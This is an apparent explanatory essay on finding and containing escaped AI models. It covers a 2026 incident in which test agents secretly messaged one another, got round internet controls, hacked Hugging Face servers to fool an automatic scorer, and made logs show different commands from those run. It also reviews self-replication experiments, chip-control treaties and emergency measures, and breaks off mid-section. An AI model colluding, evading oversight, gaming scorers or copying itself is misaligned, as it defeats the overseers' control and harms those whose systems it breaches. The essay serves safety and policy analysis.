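In other respects, weights would be harder to deal with. The vials had labels, while a forgotten model might be encrypted or have a name like "backup_final". Growing more smallpox takes a trained person and a suitable laboratory, but anyone who found a readable model could send it around the world the same day. Smallpox also has a vaccine, which limited the harm the mistake could have done, while the misuse of a model may have no equivalent remedy. Weights are easier in one way, because companies routinely wipe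 or shred old drives, which will destroy some forgotten copies without anyone knowing they were there.

### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of a hidden copy in a real case. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report, and some are probably impossible. From 8 July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages and got round the controls blocking their internet access. The agents used login credentials that people had carelessly exposed online, and flaws the agents discovered in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own commands on 41 of its production servers.

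METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early accounts had suggested that they were trying to steal the answers.

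The investigation began with the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI tool that sorts security alerts with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, after a separate alarm on its own network. Hugging Face had noticed within days that an AI was at work, but could not tell from this which model was responsible or where it was running.

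By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the unreleased model family that had done most of the damage, and reported that it had shut down everything using them. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI had overlooked this running copy for several days, even though it was looking for one and had full access to its own network. It has since moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys. These steps protect the copies OpenAI knows about, but can't establish whether another copy left its network in July.

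METR had agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, on topics such as the agents' reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment. The extent of the security breach was outside its remit, but some of its findings are still mildly reassuring. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found seven kinds of motive, none of which was copying their own weights. Nearly all the agents were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. The size of the transfers is also evidence against an escape. One of the private files that agents took from Hugging Face was 731 MB, and a 1 TB model would be almost 1,400 times as large.

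However, the evidence has serious gaps. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and agents later broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster on 19 July and obtained access tokens for a service that stores secrets. METR had no transcripts from that later period, which matters more for the weights than the attack on Hugging Face.

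The records may not be fully reliable either. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that in about 7 per cent of them, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it spotted were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Three people could not read all the material, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

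A blog post called *…but have the weights left the server?* (2026) argues that OpenAI should have to show that no copy is running on somebody else's computer, and that the public should demand this whenever an AI escapes from a test environment. Its author thinks it unlikely that a copy survives, but objects that people are treating the incident as over when nobody has asked whether one does. Reay had proposed a similar but more general rule, that everyone should presume an AI is rogue unless it can prove that it is under effective monitoring. A reader of the blog post replied that a big model needs so much fast memory that the owner of the hardware would probably notice. That is a fair point, but only about running copies, because a stored copy doesn't use fast memory.

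OpenAI can't prove that no copy exists, for the reasons Barnett gives, but it could let outsiders run a much more sensitive search. They would need records of who had opened the files containing the weights and how much data had left the network, preferably from a system that the agents could not have altered. If the chance of an escape was 2 per cent before the search, and the search would catch nine escapes in ten, finding nothing would reduce that chance to 0.2 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, and nobody has published a better figure. OpenAI says it is adding alarms for unusual volumes of data leaving its research clusters, which should make it easier to tell whether a copy escaped in any future breach.

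## Models that copy themselves

Unlike a stolen copy hidden on a drive, a model capable of autonomous replication would keep making new copies while people removed the old ones. The number of copies would fall only if people removed them faster than the model made them.

### Removal against replication

Suppose that the number of running copies doubles every *T* days, and that each day clean-up teams remove a fraction *r* of whatever is running. Each day then multiplies the number by:

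*(1 − r) × 2^(1/T)*

The number holds steady when this equals 1, which gives:

*r = 1 − 2^(−1/T)*

If copies double every three days, their number grows by 26 per cent a day, and the teams have to remove about 21 per cent of them every day to keep the number constant.

| Doubling time | Share to remove each day to hold steady |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% |
| 3 days | 21% |
| 1 week | 9% |
| 1 month | 2% |

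Small differences in effort matter a great deal near the break-even point. If 1,000 copies double every three days, teams that remove 15 per cent of the remaining copies each day will face about 7,800 after a month. Teams that remove 30 per cent a day will have 23 left, but will need 55 days to get down to the last one. At the same removal rate, that would take 19 days if the copies didn't multiply.

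One missed machine is enough to restart the growth. If the teams wipe 999 of the 1,000 copies in a day and then stop, the remaining copy will multiply back to 1,000 in 30 days. Stopping after wiping 90 per cent of the copies gains 10 days, stopping after 99 per cent gains 20, and each further tenfold cut in the surviving copies gains another 10.

A single surviving copy might be lost by chance if someone switches off or reinstalls its machine before the model has copied itself. If each copy is twice as likely to make another copy as to be lost first, the chance that a single survivor and all its descendants die out is one half. For ten survivors, the chance that all of them and their descendants die out is about one in a thousand.

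The teams can also slow the copying. Each copy needs a new machine that has a security flaw and enough memory for the model. If owners fix half of the vulnerable machines, a copy might take about twice as long to find its next target. The doubling time would rise to six days, and the teams would need to remove only 11 per cent of the copies a day. Wiping a machine without fixing the flaw is much less useful, because the model can copy itself straight back onto it. The supply of suitable machines also limits the total number of copies, and for a large model that limit may be low.

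### The parts of replication

Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute broke the ability into four parts in RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 test tasks in 20 families:

1. Getting resources, such as money and rented computers.
2. Getting the weights out of wherever the developer keeps them.
3. Starting a copy on a new machine.
4. Persisting there for a long time.

RepliBench tested five frontier models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many of the tasks involved and were improving rapidly. The models could rent machines from cloud companies and copy weights out of lightly guarded systems. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

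*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the five models, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds only 7 times in 100 would reach 50 per cent. This is a fair measure for a model that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the chances of a model whose first failure sets off an alarm.

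Success in the Institute's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. They add that the Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. But a model that scores well on separate tasks can't necessarily do them all in a row. If a model managed each of the four parts 60 per cent of the time, and its failures were independent, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

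A running copy of an open-weight model can easily get its own weights, because anyone can download them. A closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer, whose security staff may notice.

### A chain of copies across four countries

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published what they believe is the first demonstration of a model breaking into a machine and then copying its own weights there. Earlier experiments had given the model access to the target machine from the start, or had tested hacking and copying separately.

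Most runs used two simulated machines on an isolated network. An agent on one machine received a single prompt telling it to break into the other, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Nobody helped the agent after that. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers carried out more than 1,000 runs, varying the prompt, the target and the software around the model.

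The targets were made easy. Each ran a web application with one planted weakness of a common type, and had none of the firewalls or intrusion alarms that companies normally use. An agent that got into the application could also take control of the whole machine much more easily than usual. The agent was given the target in its prompt but had to find the weakness itself.

The open-weight models in the experiment, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy theirs, because an agent that uses a closed model over a network has no access to the model's weights. They copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead, a file of about 119 GB.

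| Model running the agent | Released | Weights copied | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
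| Qwen3.5-122B | | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These counts exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, and the researchers found that rewording the prompt sometimes got round them.

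The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6 in nine months. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The true rates probably lie between 2 and 18 per cent for Opus 4 and between 65 and 90 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 runs, so better hacking doesn't explain the improvement. But it transferred the weights in only 8 of those runs, and the copy answered in only 2. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of its 36 runs. Moving and starting a 119 GB model, which had been a real obstacle for Opus 4, was almost no obstacle for Opus 4.6.

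The researchers also let copies make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the copy there did the same to the one in India. Each target had a different weakness, which the prompt did not describe. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

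This was one successful chain, and most attempts fail at some step. In a similar test on simulated machines, where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. A low success rate slows growth but doesn't prevent it, because a copy that fails can try again. If each copy made one attempt an hour, one in three attempts succeeded, and there were plenty of targets, the number of copies would double about every two and a half hours.

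Few servers on the internet have an AI chip that can run one of these models, though, so targets would be limited. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers that have suitable chips and are also reachable and vulnerable, but they did not test that step. Their smaller Qwen models each ran on a single 80 GB chip, which anyone could rent for $1 to $2 an hour, so more servers could host them than could host a frontier model.

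Clean-up teams would also have to work much faster than they do now. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a 2024 report that the researchers cite found that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. By then a fast-spreading model would have reached most of the machines it could use. Defenders can also automate their work. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did so in July, though its first attempt to analyse the intrusion, with commercial frontier models, failed.

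Shutting down an agent that runs on a closed model doesn't stop the copies it has already started. Anthropic could cut off an agent running on Opus 4.6 in minutes, but its Qwen copies would keep running. Qwen is a weaker model, so the copies might lack the abilities that made the original dangerous. Clearing every infected machine wouldn't eliminate Qwen either, because the same weights are available for download. In some runs the agent, unprompted, downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. Removing the weights from Hugging Face would at least force agents to transfer the large file themselves.

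All these agents copied a model because somebody told them to. A criminal or a state could give the same instruction to release a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built in a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices. It ran open-weight models on the machines it had captured, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing and no AI company could cut it off. There is much weaker evidence that a model would start copying itself unprompted. METR found no sign of this in the agents it analysed after the breach of Hugging Face.

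### Fifteen television boxes

The shortage of machines with AI chips would matter less if a model could spread through household gadgets. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman argued, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

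*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers first tested whether such devices could run a useful model. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the model, but together the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens a second.

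At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens takes 21 minutes. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to find a new device and set up a copy, it would need about three days. The 100,000 is a guess, but the result is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of copies would take days to double. Each copy of a model this size would also need 15 boxes to host it, so a thousand copies would need 15,000.

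A smaller model runs faster but makes more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory and got about 13 tokens a second. He gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse anything else. When he asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, the model produced a command to switch it on. A model that fails at such a simple task seems unlikely to break into nearby televisions.

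The Anthropic researchers also tested whether models could do the installing and spreading. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. To test spreading, they built a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and started a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole cycle, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

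Unlike an ordinary worm, which needs its author's help to improve, small models got better at the setup task when each generation left notes for the next. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The test is simplified, but they think small replicators may be possible soon after small models reach that level. They write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator," as quoted by Saxton.

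The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the study's stated limits and the objections to it. The imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, so the researchers treat the results as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread, so the test had the kind of central off switch that the researchers warn a real replicator would lack.

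Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux and head of CIQ, wrote that the experiments had shown no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He pointed out that the researchers had launched the programs with their own software, prompted them to spread and deliberately left the targets open. Nolan reports that he called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it had still not shown what its headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

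Kurtzer is right about what the eight-device test showed. His point about the prompts matters less, because a criminal can write the same prompt. Palisade's models did some of what he found missing. They broke into their targets and copied their own weights over, though they needed expensive chips. Neither team has shown a small model breaking into cheap devices, running on them and spreading further without an outside server. The forecast that this will happen soon depends on small models combining abilities that the researchers mostly tested one at a time, and small models currently fail at combining them.

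### How people dealt with Conficker

The history of the computer worm Conficker gives some idea of how cleaning up a self-copying model might go. The worm started spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. It infected millions of machines, and some estimates put the peak as high as 15 million.

Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to fight the Conficker worm. Each day, infected computers checked a new list of internet addresses for instructions. The group worked out the lists in advance and took control of the addresses, so the worm's makers could largely no longer give it orders. This made Conficker far less dangerous, but it did not remove the worm from any computer.

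Most of the removal was routine. Microsoft fixed the flaw and delivered a removal tool through automatic updates, antivirus programs caught many other infections, and people threw away old computers. Even so, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the working group had cut off the worm's makers. If the peak was 10 million, the number had fallen by an average of about 0.1 per cent a day.

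Some infections lasted because nobody was maintaining the machine. Owners of unlicensed copies of Windows often didn't install updates, and Conficker blocked security websites and interfered with updating. An infected computer usually still worked, so its owner had little reason to look for a problem. The Delft researchers found that factors such as the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation in infections between countries, and that national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect.

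Taking over the addresses it contacted and fixing the flaw it exploited both worked against Conficker, but these measures would work less well against a replicating model. A model that carries its own weights and prompt doesn't need to contact anyone for orders, so there may be no addresses to take over. Conficker relied heavily on one flaw, which a single update could close everywhere, whereas in Palisade's chain the same model got through three different weaknesses. Fixing any one would have protected some machines, but the copies could have kept looking for other machines.

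A model's size, on the other hand, helps the defenders. Conficker was well under a megabyte, and practically any Windows computer could run it. Palisade's agents moved 119 GB, which is hundreds of thousands of times as much data, and a network operator has some chance of noticing a transfer that large. The copy then keeps an expensive chip busy, and the chip's owner is more likely to investigate than someone with an infected family computer. But large transfers and busy chips are routine at a company that trains or hosts models. Air and colleagues also found that their agents moved the files in several ways, with no fixed pattern that a detector could match.

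Large models would also spread more slowly. In 2003, the number of machines infected by a tiny worm called Slammer doubled about every eight and a half seconds at first, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to respond. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about two hours just to send its weights over a fast data-centre link, and it could run only on a large group of chips. There might be few enough possible hosts for officials to telephone the owners. Officials would still have to get every owner to check, because a single rack left running the model could start the spread again.

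The TV boxes offer conditions closer to those in which Conficker persisted. Many off-brand boxes never get security updates, and hardly anyone checks them for malware. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than 10 million hijacked Android devices, many of them cheap TV boxes and some infected before they were sold. If a model could run on such devices and its copies doubled every three days, 21 per cent of them would have to be removed every day to stop their number growing. That is some 200 times the average net rate at which Conficker declined. Owners are unlikely to remove copies that fast. The makers of the boxes might be able to push out an update, and internet providers could block infected homes. A slow worm would give them weeks to organise this while there were still few copies, provided that somebody noticed it early.

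## Controlling the chips that copies need

An authority that can't find every hidden copy of a dangerous model could instead control the AI chips that the copies need, though even if this worked, it would only suppress the copies, not destroy them.

### Why chips are easier to track than weights

Unlike a file, a chip can be in only one place, so a stolen chip is missing from its owner's inventory. Chips are also expensive. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in mid-2025.

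Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Most come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a technically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to build its own supply chain. China has started building one, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

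Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Analysts add up different chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

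Satellites can spot large data centres. A government could put one inside a mountain and run it on diesel generators, but powering 10,000 chips would take about a tank truck of fuel a day. The 20 chips that could hold Kimi K3 would need a five-hundredth as much, and a day's supply would fit in the boot of a car.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that argues for halting work on superintelligence. Barnett co-wrote the paper and Yudkowsky founded the institute, so agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from training a superintelligence, which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying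 out the destruction of humanity. But a government trying to deny hardware to a dangerous model would need many of the same measures.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. The main steps are:

1. Within 120 days, each member finds every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. It registers their locations and serial numbers, and updates the register at least every 90 days.
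2. Members bring these clusters under monitoring. Large data centres can stay where they are and keep their owners, while owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.
3. Monitors follow newly made AI chips from the factory to a declared site. Moving chips later requires 14 days' notice and approval, and the coalition would normally refuse sales to non-members.
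4. Inspectors check how the chips at declared sites are used, with the help of cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operators' own records. If they can't tell, the operator has to switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many. Sixteen chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. The threshold also fits the treaty's limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which a training run would need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the treaty would ban it. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, that finding sites with 1,000 is uncertain, and that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

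Their own timetable casts doubt on the 120-day deadline. In an appendix, they expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. These small clusters matter most for running a stray copy of a frontier model, although they matter least for training one.

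A member that suspects a hidden site can ask for a "challenge inspection". The host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search anyone leaving. This works better for chips than for weights, because servers have to be physically moved, while a terabyte of weights could be sent over a network in 13 minutes. The Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Both would run separate intelligence efforts to check on each other, which partly makes up for this.

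A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions" against members or non-members, including hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

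### What 16 chips can run

Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB of memory. The table compares that limit with the weights of models sized earlier.

| Model | Weights | Share of the limit | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, four-bit | 13.5 GB | 1% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 9% | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3, eight-bit | 675 GB | 53% | Yes |
| One trillion parameters, eight-bit | 1,000 GB | 78% | Yes |
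| Kimi K3, official files | 1,560 GB | 122% | No |
| Ten trillion parameters, four-bit | 5,000 GB | 391% | No |

The eight-chip H200 server that can run Mistral Large 3 is also under the limit on computing power, so its owner wouldn't have to declare it. Kimi K3 exceeds the memory limit by only 280 GB, and someone could keep that part of the model in ordinary computer memory, which the limit doesn't count.

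The threshold would be more effective against a ten-trillion-parameter model, which needs about four times the permitted memory even at four bits per parameter. People couldn't get round the limit by linking several small clusters, because chips that work together count as one cluster under the treaty. They could still distil the model into a smaller one.

Above the threshold, inspectors would look for training, so a copy of a dangerous model could run at a declared site without breaking the rules. Connecting the chips with slow cables is one way to prevent training, since current training methods need far more communication between chips than inference does, but many copies could still answer prompts.

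The authors allow this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing models, and they judged that as of August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They also accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models already released, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Their judgement of existing models predates Kimi K3, Mythos and the breach of Hugging Face, and they warned then that monitoring would get harder the longer models kept improving.

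Modifications that stay under 10²² operations would need no approval. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that limit is high enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 17 billion tokens. A few dozen examples can undo a model's refusals, so someone could make a permitted copy dangerous while staying well within the limit.

### Watching what the chips run

Barnett thinks that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor inference too. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or check that chips run only approved models. A list of approved models has an advantage against stray copies because a disguised variant wouldn't be on it, whereas a list of banned models would need constant updating to include new variants.

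Governments would also have to monitor smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest that the threshold might have to fall to eight H100s, but those have 640 GB of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at four bits. Governments would have to limit unmonitored clusters to six chips to exclude a model of that size, and register anyone with two chips to exclude Qwen3.5-122B, which AI agents copied from machine to machine in Palisade's experiments.

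The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report how they are used, even if a competent state secretly tries to tamper with them. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the chips, because remote checks are little use if the owner can decline the software update they require.

Monitoring chips for forbidden work would reduce privacy the most, because people or software would have to examine prompts and answers. AI companies already do some of this on their own services, but doing it on every AI chip would expose the work of hospitals, law firms and armies to an outside authority. Checking only which model is running would reveal much less, but a university that had retrained a model for its own research would need permission to use it.

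The restrictions would also hurt businesses. A firm with one server might have to give it up and rent computing power instead, and Barnett already recommends steering small buyers towards the cloud. This would keep chips in places that are easy to monitor, but it would also send more business to the few companies that own most of the chips. If a data centre were switched off because inspectors couldn't verify what it was running, its customers would lose the services they had built on it.

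The loss of sovereignty may be harder to accept than either. Foreign inspectors would need some access to military and intelligence sites, and the draft allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. A country that relied on those chips for public services would be giving the United States and China the means to shut those services down.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that a private company with an obedient superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that joint control and narrow rules would limit the abuse. The comparison is persuasive if the alternative is superintelligence, but weaker if the danger is a model that helps terrorists without giving anyone control of the world. The case for permanent monitoring would then have to rest on the lives it could save.

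### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the results show how well governments can track chips that buyers have a strong reason to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

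Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. It started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and unreported smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about activity that nobody has observed.

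In the largest alleged chip-smuggling case, which involves servers worth $2.5 billion, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, in March 2026. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the alleged scheme used false documents and got through audits with dummy equipment. Treaty inspectors would therefore have to test the machines as well as count them. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. No one has publicly established where the rest went.

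Customs figures don't match either. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions, which had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. If each had 80 GB of memory, 56 chips could hold two copies of Kimi K3, yet an export official might reasonably overlook so few.

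A Chinese government that had joined the treaty could probably find many of the smuggled chips, because reselling them is legal inside China. The United States would still have to rely on China's count of the chips it had found. The estimated 660,000 smuggled chips would make about 41,000 clusters of 16, and the treaty would not require anyone to declare these clusters.

### Is the chance to track chips narrowing?

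Barnett thinks smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely. The number of chips in small or unknown hands has almost certainly grown, even though the share held by the five largest companies rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The world's total stock also grew, and even if it only doubled in that time, the amount outside those companies rose by more than half. Most of that amount may be in other large data centres with known owners.

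Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. It also found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A threshold based on raw computing power therefore permits more inference with each new generation of chips, although the treaty's separate limit on memory would restrain this somewhat.

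If governments found 99 per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 150,000. How much that matters depends on what they want to prevent. Scattered among small owners, those chips would be of little use for training a frontier model unless somebody found a good way to link them. But they would be enough for more than 9,000 clusters of 16, each able to run a trillion-parameter model on its own. Governments probably still have time to bring most large-scale training under control, but it may already be too late to control who runs models of that size.

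### Objections and replies

States may refuse to let inspectors in. The treaty would give them a reason to agree, because only members could own large clusters or buy new chips freely. It would also allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this unfair. Their main argument that states would agree is that leaders who understood the danger would accept inspection in order to have their rivals inspected. That is plausible, but they concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025. If it takes a disaster to persuade them, the dangerous model will already exist.

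Chips already sold are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues want governments to track these as well as new chips. The new ones will soon outnumber the old, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. To find the old chips, Scher and colleagues would use sales records, compulsory reporting, offers to buy chips, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. They don't expect ever to register every chip, but these methods should find most of the large clusters.

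AI chips usually last only a few years, and the treaty would send new ones to declared sites, so owners of small unmonitored clusters would struggle to replace chips that failed. A treaty that lasted long enough might gradually leave the copies without suitable hardware. Careful owners could delay this by using their chips lightly and keeping spares.

Controlling chips would also fail if ordinary computers became good enough to run the model. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, which is at the slow end of estimates, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection against secret training. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be wrong to try. They would instead ban research into more efficient training methods and AI chips, though they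 admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. A ban could slow the improvement of home computers, but it wouldn't stop people from running a small model on the ones they already own.

Barnett, Scher and their colleagues would therefore prefer that nobody train a catastrophically dangerous model. Monitoring is far easier before a model exists. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents could form at most 600 clusters of 25,000, roughly the size that could train a frontier model in four months. The same chips could form more than a million groups of 13, each large enough to hold a trillion parameters at eight bits. If a dangerous model that fits on 13 chips already exists, governments have to monitor all of these small groups, rather than just the 600 clusters that could train one, or accept that some copies will run.

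## Emergency measures on a global scale

Registering chips and inspecting data centres would take months or years. If a dangerous model were already running in many countries and about to kill large numbers of people, governments would need something faster. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three measures the United States might manage alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: exploding nuclear weapons in space, shutting down the internet, or releasing other AI programs to fight the dangerous one. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he had noticed that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or cause as many problems as they solved.

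The AI in this scenario is more independent than any existing model. It has spread around the world, can operate physical machinery, and can keep running without people to maintain its hardware. Destroying it would mean stopping every running instance, deleting every known copy, making sure no hidden copy survived, and preventing anyone from remaking it. Most emergency measures aim only to stop the running instances.

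### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of the air below, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which sends a burst of radio energy towards the ground. The sharpest part of the pulse lasts about a millionth of a second and induces a voltage in any wire it meets. For a short wire, this is roughly:

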